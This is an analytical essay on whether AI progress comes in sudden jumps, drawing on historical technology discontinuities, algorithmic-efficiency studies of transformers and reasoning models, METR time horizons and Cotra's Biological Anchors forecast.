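A jump can also occur when a technology improves steadily in one respect but can't be used for a task until it passes a threshold in another. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aircraft did not have enough range for a non-stop crossing until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed appeared in the transatlantic record at once.

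Long-range missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft at the time. Grace points out that someone who compared the trends in rocket and aircraft speeds could have predicted this jump, even though past ocean crossings showed no sign of it.

Only about half of the ten events involved a new kind of technology replacing an old one. The *Great Eastern* was the same kind of technology as earlier ships, but about five times as heavy as any of them. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, seems to have built it mainly because he thought it was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years. The second telegraph cable owed much to the persistence of Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable and raised much of the money.

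A compute-based forecast can account for a jump in spending more easily than a jump in method. Spending is already an input to the model, so a forecaster can estimate how much more a company or government could afford and recalculate the date. The forecaster has no such number to change for an idea nobody has had yet.

### How far to trust the base rate

The finding that 32% of trends had at least one large, robust jump comes from technologies that people had suggested because they looked discontinuous. AI Impacts therefore treats 32% as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The researchers may have missed some jumps, because they studied certain trends for only part of their history and required clear data. But deliberately choosing cases to find jumps probably affected the figure more.

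The yearly rate is even more uncertain, because it depends on how one averages records of very different lengths. Suppose one trend covers 5,000 years and another covers 100, and each has one jump. Their rates are 0.0002 and 0.01 a year, which average 0.0051. Pooling the records gives two jumps in 5,100 years, or about 0.0004 a year. The figure of 0.001 comes from averaging the rates of separate trends. Pooling all the years in the dataset gives only about 0.0002, largely because some trends begin with thousands of years of poor data.

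Neither figure is obviously right for a modern technology. Nine of the ten events happened after 1850, so a rate that weights antiquity heavily is probably too low for the present. But better records of recent events could explain some of this concentration, and Grace found no clear rise in the rate of jumps since 1800.

The size and number of jumps can depend on the curve used for the past trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply until it reaches infinity at a fixed date. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven jumps of ten years or more when measured against the usual curves and none when measured against a hyperbola. The hyperbola fits the warship data up to that time well, but it reaches infinity in the late 1860s. A shipbuilder who trusted it in 1855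 would have expected ships of unlimited size within about fifteen years, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

A curve chosen after the event can therefore make a jump disappear even if it would not have helped anyone forecast the jump. The choice of curve is more limited when the earlier data already fit a simple one well. Trends that looked consistently linear or exponential were about half as likely to have a jump as those that switched between the two. Grace expects the dataset to contain many small errors but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten events.

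### A less selective list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid choosing cases because they looked discontinuous. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, and read briefly about each one. The list includes aviation, radar, candles, condoms and roller coasters. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

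These judgements did not require a numerical trend, so "big" is a looser standard than "large and robust". Sempere guessed that about a third of the big cases would meet the stricter standard on closer study, which gives 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%. Eight technologies on the list also appeared in the earlier investigation, which found large, robust jumps in three. That roughly supports the guess of a third, but eight is a very small sample.

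Sempere estimated a yearly rate from how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. The average is 1,055 years when counted from each technology's earliest origins, or about 0.001 jumps a year. It falls to 88 years, or a little over 0.01 jumps a year, if printing is left out and the count starts in 1750 or when the technology began, whichever is later. Sempere combined the higher rate with a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump to get a rate of about 0.001 a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

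The agreement with the earlier figure is less impressive than it looks, because the average of 88 years includes only technologies that did jump, and turning it into a constant yearly chance assumes that a jump is equally likely at every stage of a technology's life. The estimate also depends on one person's reading of encyclopaedia articles. Sempere acknowledged that somebody interested in discontinuities might see too many of them, but he also thought that the robustness requirement excludes real jumps that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

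Critics also questioned particular cases. Powered flight was new, but the first aircraft had little practical effect. The MOSFET, the type of transistor later used in integrated circuits, was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor. The cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate when it appeared. Some other cases may reflect rapid growth in use or production, which can happen without a jump in performance.

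The breadth of a category could matter too, because a broad one like "robotics" contains many separate technologies, and at least one of them is likely to have jumped even if jumps are rare in each. Sempere checked this by dividing the list into broad and narrow categories, and found big jumps in 24% of each. Another objection is that a 24% chance of a jump somewhere in a technology's history implies a much smaller chance of one at a particular point, such as when AI first reaches human-level ability.

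For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to about 30%, with a rate of perhaps 2% a year if one occurs. He based these numbers on his experience as a forecaster and did not derive them from the 50 cases.

### Why years of progress are a poor measure for AI

All these estimates depend on what counts as a jump, and the same improvement is a jump of more years if the technology was improving slowly before. On the rounded figures above, chemical explosives improved by only about 1.4% per decade, so a sudden 1.4% improvement would be a ten-year jump. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump requires a ten-billionfold gain, and a large jump would require a gain of 10¹⁰⁰, which no new method could plausibly provide.

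At AI's rate of growth, neither Fat Man's gain in explosive power nor the *Great Eastern*'s gain in weight would qualify as even a moderate jump. Weight for weight, Fat Man was about 2,250 times as powerful as the best chemical explosive. A gain of that size in training efficiency would equal about 3.4 years of progress if effective compute were growing tenfold a year, and only two years if it were growing 50-fold. The *Great Eastern*'s fivefold gain in weight would equal about eight months of progress at tenfold growth.

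The base rate of 0.001 a year covers only jumps of at least a hundred years of progress, while a forecaster who expects some capability in six years would care about a jump of one or two. The rate therefore cannot be used as the chance that a new method will upset an AI forecast. The dataset's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had no jump of more than ten years, but that does not rule out smaller jumps that would matter to such a forecast.

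A test's maximum score also limits how large a jump it can measure. If the best AI system scores 40% on a test and the record has been rising by 20 points a year, a new system with a perfect score would be only three years ahead of the trend, so the test couldn't show a ten-year jump however capable the system was.

Measuring a gain by its proportional size avoids some of these problems, because a thousandfold improvement is the same factor however fast the earlier trend was. The share of progress that comes from jumps also depends less on how fast a technology was improving. In the trends that AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps accounted for 16% of progress on a logarithmic scale, though AI Impacts still used years to decide which advances to include.

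## Did earlier changes of method in AI show up as jumps?

AI researchers have replaced their main methods several times since 2010, and for some of these changes there is enough data to compare progress before and after. None of the changes measured so far produced a clear jump of ten years' worth of progress. The transformer and reasoning models probably each put progress ahead by several months to three years. Progress after both was also faster than it would otherwise have been, and within a few years the faster pace mattered more than the initial jump.

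### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 an annual contest tested how well programs could label them. In 2012 a team entered AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own visual features from the photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other team from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's jump in three ways. AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend if the error rate had been falling linearly, four if its logarithm had, and six if its reciprocal had been rising linearly. The researchers prefer the logarithm or the reciprocal because they expect that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

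There were only two earlier contests, so the old rate of progress has to be estimated from one year-on-year change. On the reciprocal measure, AlexNet made seven years' worth of progress in one year, which put it six years ahead. If the usual rate had been half the rate between 2010 and 2011, the same result would represent fourteen years' worth of progress and a jump of thirteen years, which would count as a moderate discontinuity. The jumps on the other two measures would rise only to seven and nine years. A jump of a hundred years on the reciprocal measure would require the usual rate to have been about a fourteenth of the measured one, which seems unlikely.

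AlexNet also left a lot of room for improvement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the more accurate human annotator, less than a third of AlexNet's. Later researchers closed the gap by refining neural networks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

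### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three quarters of their games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating rose roughly in a straight line between 1984 and 2018, with no jump of ten or more years' progress. The association's comparison did not include IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because it was a purpose-built machine.

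The largest departure from the trend was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also rose sharply at about that time, although their hardware had not changed, so the new program must account for part of the jump. The faster computer probably accounts for the rest, because the jump on the Swedish list exceeded those on the other lists by roughly the 120 points that the average program on it gained.

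Chess is a weak test of what a new paradigm does, because the leading programs worked in the same basic way for nearly all of this period. They searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with formulas that programmers had designed and tuned. The ratings show that refining one method and running it on faster computers can produce steady progress for more than thirty years.

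### Go

In Go, the basic method did change, after decades of slow progress. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and says programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987. Ten years later they were still far from professional strength. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* includes games from 1997 in which three apprentice professionals gave the computer a head start of eleven stones, and one of them still won.

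By 2015 the best Go programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, played like strong amateurs. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many games that might follow it. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined this search with two kinds of neural network. A "policy network" suggested promising moves, and a "value network" estimated who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five of their formal games, though it lost two of five informal games played with less time per move.

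Many people saw this as a break with the past. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, among those who take AlphaGo as evidence that AI can progress discontinuously. The argument is that AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology.

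In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argued that much of AlphaGo's apparent jump came from hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on a large cluster, and the largest cluster DeepMind tested had 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. The smallest version, which used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 on the smallest configuration to well over 3,000 on the largest, roughly from amateur to professional level, with no change in the algorithm.

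Other teams were already adopting neural networks. Darkforest, a program by one or two researchers at Facebook, had improved by two or three amateur grades in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached an even higher grade. In a chart that compared AlphaGo with the Go programs of a year earlier, some of DeepMind's apparent lead was therefore progress that the whole field was making. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than had worked on any earlier Go program that Brundage knew of.

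However, some evidence suggests that AlphaGo's strength came from its new method as well as from a larger computer. According to Brundage, its networks were stronger than every earlier program even without tree search. Running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of similar size would have shown how much of the difference was due to hardware, but nobody had done that.

Forecasts differed on when computers would overtake the best Go players. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so an updated forecast from Yamashita would probably have given a later date. Brundage estimates that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. It is unclear whether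 it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and staff. AI Impacts did not include Go in its dataset, so there is no figure comparable to those for image recognition and chess.

A compute-based forecaster could have anticipated some of this jump. Earlier trends reflected what small teams could do with modest computers, and a wealthy company could always have spent more. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether Go performance would have jumped at all if companies could have made money from it earlier. They might then have used large clusters sooner, spreading the gain over several years.

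Later versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo improved quickly. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. By October a new version, which had learned only by playing against itself, had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. This result also answered Brundage's 2016 question about how much AlphaGo depended on its large collection of human games.

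### The transformer

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and estimated that language modelling methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. On average, efficiency grew 2.83 times a year, doubling every eight months. This average would be the same whether the gain came from many small ideas or a few large ones, so it can't confirm the first impression that language modelling improved much more smoothly than Go.

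The difference matters for predicting the next change of method. If many small changes produced most of the progress, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, the average should be fairly reliable, because it depends little on any one idea. If a few large changes produced most of it, the average hides long periods in which researchers found little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and later revised, tries to settle the question with experiments.

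Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, which is small by current standards. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most of the gains in these ablations were small. A newer activation function, the formula that determines each unit's output, made training about 17% more efficient. A newer way of representing word order made it 44% more efficient, and different learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gain, 87%, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals.

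Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7. They could not test three other improvements well, but published estimates put the gains at about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying in these gains brings the total to about 76, nearly 300 times less than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

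One possible explanation is that the gains were larger in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained series of LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million. One series of transformers used modern components and another used components from about 2017. They tuned the learning rate and fitted a scaling law for each series.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the higher of two error levels, and 29 times as much to reach the lower one. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula for the compute-equivalent gain with a steeper curve, the transformer's advantage grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute. The older transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's. The later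 refinements to the transformer therefore helped by about the same factor at every size tested, while the change from LSTMs to transformers helped more as models grew.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and combined them with the calculated gain from rebalancing model size and training data.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
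|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes make up the 88% mentioned earlier, but the total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many small improvements might account for the difference. The estimate may also be too high. Whitfill (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, argues that correcting for a bias in the historical data could reduce it by about a factor of ten, enough to close the gap.

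*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that progress in methods has been more punctuated than the smooth average suggests, but this does not show that the transformer caused a large jump in ability. Extending the fitted curves to 2017 levels of compute gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times. Compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year. If methods were also improving 2.83-fold a year, effective compute was growing nearly 12-fold a year, and a 77-fold gain would equal about 1.8 years of progress. Even if methods had otherwise stood still, it would equal only about three years.

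A direct comparison from the time gives a somewhat smaller gain than the 60 times that Ho and colleagues estimated. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which compared it with other systems on translation. For English to German, a group of older networks working together took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23 times less. For English to French, a larger transformer matched a similar group with about a fiftieth of the compute. Sanderson and colleagues therefore estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times, which would equal 1.2 to 1.6 years at the same rate of growth.

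Much of the transformer's benefit came later, as developers trained larger models. If researchers invent a method with a steeper scaling curve and then discover nothing else, steady growth in compute still increases the best models' efficiency relative to the old method by a constant factor each year. The average then shows exponential progress in algorithms from a single invention.

The transformer therefore helped developers who could afford large models the most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress in methods they reviewed could amount to a gain of only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They estimate a gain of thousands of times at the largest scales of 2023. Computer hardware improved by more than 20 times in a decade, or about 32 times if its performance doubled every two years.

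The transformer's design helps explain why scale mattered. An LSTM processes text one step at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the pieces of a text at once during training and can keep many chips busy. But its attention mechanism also adds computation, which may outweigh the benefits in a small model. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes. In their own experiments with small language models, improvements of the kind they call compute-dependent were harmful at the smaller of two sizes and had roughly no net effect at the larger. Combined, improvements that don't depend on scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Small refinements are therefore useful to a developer with little compute, even if they explain little of the progress at the frontier.

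### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design, each using more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

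Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% measures how quickly LSTMs would be falling behind if anyone still trained them at the frontier, not how much easier it is becoming to improve on current models. If a forecaster starts from today's transformer and multiplies its expected growth in compute by an efficiency rate measured against LSTMs, they count part of the transformer's scaling advantage twice, because the transformer's own scaling law already includes it.

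The same problem would affect a forecast made just after a new method arrived. Compared with the transformer, a successor with a steeper curve might appear to improve rapidly for years without any further discovery, but its developers would need ever more compute to sustain that pace.

### How firm the transformer result is

The experiments were small, so applying their results to large models requires a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and trained on 40 tokens per weight. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The notable model of 2023 used roughly 65,000 times as much.

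Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed to the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curves to a measured result, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the measured gain under the assumptions they tried, so the conclusion that a few changes dominate is more certain than the size of the total.

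The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the larger LSTMs could make their curve steeper and reduce the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that an older training procedure was inherently worse for transformers, until a study found settings that made the difference very small.

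The estimate for rebalancing model size and data assumes that developers followed a 2020 recipe, which recommended too little data for large models, until a 2022 paper corrected it. For many models, nobody outside the companies knows which recipe the developers used.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. They cite researchers who found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but who claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. They also cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that is right about recent models, a study of network designs up to 2023 may be a poor guide to where progress comes from now. Counting only training FLOP also leaves out changes that made training faster or more stable, and changes, such as training on instructions, that made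 models more useful at almost the same level of error.

Given these limits, the view that many small changes matter is still fairly plausible for data and for recent years. But the experiments are strong evidence against it for network design between 2017 and 2023. Reversing four refinements together reduced a transformer's efficiency by only a quarter. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM reduced efficiency far more, and that loss grew with model size even within the range tested.

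### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The data on what followed are much better than those for AlexNet or the transformer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures of ability: Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, METR's time-horizon estimates, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

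The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola. One used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, which allowed both a sudden jump and a change of slope. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This test is stricter than choosing the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

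On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. Several curves that steepen gradually also predicted well, so the data do not establish a precise rate or rule out a smoother acceleration.

WeirdML showed neither a jump nor a faster trend, and a single straight line predicted it best. The researchers suggest that the test may be too unlike the tasks companies have focused their training on. Models get only five attempts to submit a working program and can't use outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

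A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, fitted one trend line to reasoning models and another to other models. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points on the capabilities index and the other was at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of roughly 6 points a year. The 90% ranges for a new model on each line overlap, so the jump could have been considerably smaller or larger.

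The change in slope soon mattered more than the initial jump. By June 2026 the line for reasoning models had reached 162. If the older line had continued at the same rate, it would have been at about 144, so the best models were nearly three years ahead of it. A forecaster who had added nine months of progress for the new method in 2024 and then gone back to the old rate would have missed most of the change.

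Reasoning models may not have caused all of this acceleration. The best score among non-reasoning models rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024. Over the next twelve months it rose to 137.6, almost as fast as the later trend for reasoning models. The scores cover few models and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that progress had begun to speed up before September 2024, or at least that something other than reasoning was also helping.

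An earlier analysis by Epoch AI suggests the same thing. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the index and placed the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. The rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% interval for the bend's date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before o1-preview's release. However, this method requires the two lines to meet. If scores actually jumped in September, the fitted line would have to steepen before then to reach the higher scores, which would make the bend appear too early.

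### How much compute was reasoning worth?

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), written by Ho and Berg for Epoch AI, expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. By that curve, GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Other tests and a pair of Claude models gave results between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

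A tenfold gain equals one year of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about seven months if it grows 50-fold a year. This compute-based estimate is close to the nine months estimated from the capabilities index. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely on similar tests, many of them in mathematics and science.

Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on the tests they used. This is hard to reconcile with other researchers' estimates that the transformer brought gains of 20 to 77 times in 2017. The figures are based on different measures of performance and different amounts of compute, so comparing them cannot establish which change was more important.

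The tenfold figure also combines the effect of reinforcement learning, which taught the models to reason better, with the effect of writing much more before answering. With extended thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text as without it. Ho and Berg estimate that training and longer thinking contributed about equally for the Claude models. Part of what looks like a gain in efficiency was therefore a shift of compute from training to use.

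The estimate could be too low for another reason. The curve for the older models reflects better methods as well as more compute, which makes extra compute look more effective than it was. Which models to pair is also uncertain, because the companies don't say exactly which older model each reasoning model came from.

The benefit varied a lot between tasks. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed almost no improvement. Models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, but a great deal at competition mathematics. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically, which provides a clear signal for reinforcement learning, and companies have worked hard on both subjects. Mathematics and programming also make up much of the data behind the three measures that accelerated, so those measures may overstate how much AI progress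 has sped up in general.

### The trend in time horizons

METR's data show a similar acceleration in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used more tasks than the original study and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
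| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of about 17 if it doubles every 89 days. The whole-period figure is the same for both sets of tasks partly because METR reused the earliest models' old results instead of re-testing them.

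The choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration. With the revised tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the trend from the older models to the newer one steeper. METR thinks the revised set is better overall, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

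More recent results are harder to use. In March 2026, after publishing these doubling times, METR corrected a statistical mistake, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Since May, METR has also warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the tests contain too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. A further jump in ability could therefore go unmeasured.

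Epoch AI's index is less affected by this problem, and it gives no clear sign that the faster trend has ended. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, slightly above the fitted line. No model in the data had beaten it by 1 September, but an earlier record lasted longer, from December 2024 to March 2025.

The faster trend may eventually slow somewhat. When a method uses a very small share of a developer's compute, as reinforcement learning did in 2024, the compute spent on it can grow much faster than the total. Once the method uses a large share, that compute can grow only about as fast as the total does. The faster trend may therefore reflect a temporary rise in reinforcement learning's share of compute. A forecaster who extends that trend for many years is assuming either that reinforcement learning will keep giving unusually high returns or that another method will take its place.

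## Was the best-known compute-based forecast undone by a new paradigm?

Ajeya Cotra wrote her Biological Anchors report in 2020, four years before the first reasoning models appeared. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, which many forecasters now think is about twenty years too late. Most of the error seems to have occurred because she expected AI methods to become more efficient much more slowly than they did. If an unforeseen method had caused it instead, the error would be strong evidence against compute-based forecasting in general.

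### How Cotra reached a date

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. She wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started with the brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with a central figure of 10¹⁵. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the central figure, to allow for the shortcomings of current network designs. She then used the usual ratio of computation to weights in neural networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

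Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra's formula was

training compute = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, and P is its number of weights. H, the "horizon", is the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on its performance. K and α are constants based on existing networks, and KP^α is the number of horizon-length stretches of experience that training requires. If that number is 10¹³ and F is 10¹⁶, training takes 10³¹ FLOP with a horizon of 100 seconds and 10³⁷ FLOP with a horizon of 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and her median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on its length.

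Cotra also estimated the requirement in three other ways and gave each possibility a weight. Scott Alexander lists rounded figures in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His figures for the neural networks are somewhat lower than Cotra's medians, and the weights he lists add up to 90%.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
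|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | Feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | As many learned values as the human genome could hold | 10³³ | 10% |
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

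Cotra then estimated how quickly these requirements would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of national income.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. By 2040, the price of compute and the amount required would each have halved eight times, reducing the cost to about $150 billion. The largest budget would have grown to about $180 billion, so a developer could just afford the run. Cotra repeated this kind of calculation for every anchor, with wide ranges around each, and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost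 80% by 2100.

### What Cotra assumed about unknown methods

Cotra allowed that developers might use a different method from the one whose cost she estimated. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, quotes her reasoning in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She argued that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. The cheaper route might use a paradigm that does not descend from modern machine learning. By this reasoning, her probabilities would be too low.

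She also saw reasons for the model to err in the opposite direction. In the short term, developers might have enough compute but lack suitable data or enough time to test their systems. She therefore expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI by about 2025 and to understate it by about 2075, when someone would probably have found an entirely different path. She treated the overall result as a rough central estimate, judging that the opposing errors roughly cancelled, and acknowledged that she had combined many considerations informally.

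### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that no adjustment of this kind could fix the method. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imagined opponents, including Open Philanthropy and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and extrapolated the growth in computer speed to find when a supercomputer would match it. His hardware forecast was very accurate, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2010, or knew how to.

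According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about algorithms and cognition, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available compute, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the compute required. AGI becomes possible when available compute, which is rising, reaches the required amount, which is falling, so extrapolating available compute alone cannot give a date.

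The imagined Moravec replies that a thousandfold error would move the date by only ten years, because computers improve so quickly. Compute-based forecasts do have this advantage, but it helps only if the forecaster estimates the right quantity. Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run a brain-sized system. The deep learning that later succeeded also needed an enormous separate training phase, which hardly anyone in 1988 had reason to expect.

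Yudkowsky compares the method to forecasting AGI from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy. Karnofsky disagrees with the comparison because AI performance has improved steadily with compute. If it had improved the same way with useful power consumption, he would want a forecast based on power too.

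Cotra had included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky thought her rate could not represent a change of method. He argued that if the compute required halves every two to three years, researchers using only pre-transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its compute, and researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. He considered both implausible.

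Later measurements support him on the transformer. The estimated gain for 2017 is 20- to 77-fold, which would have taken 11 to 16 years at Cotra's rate.

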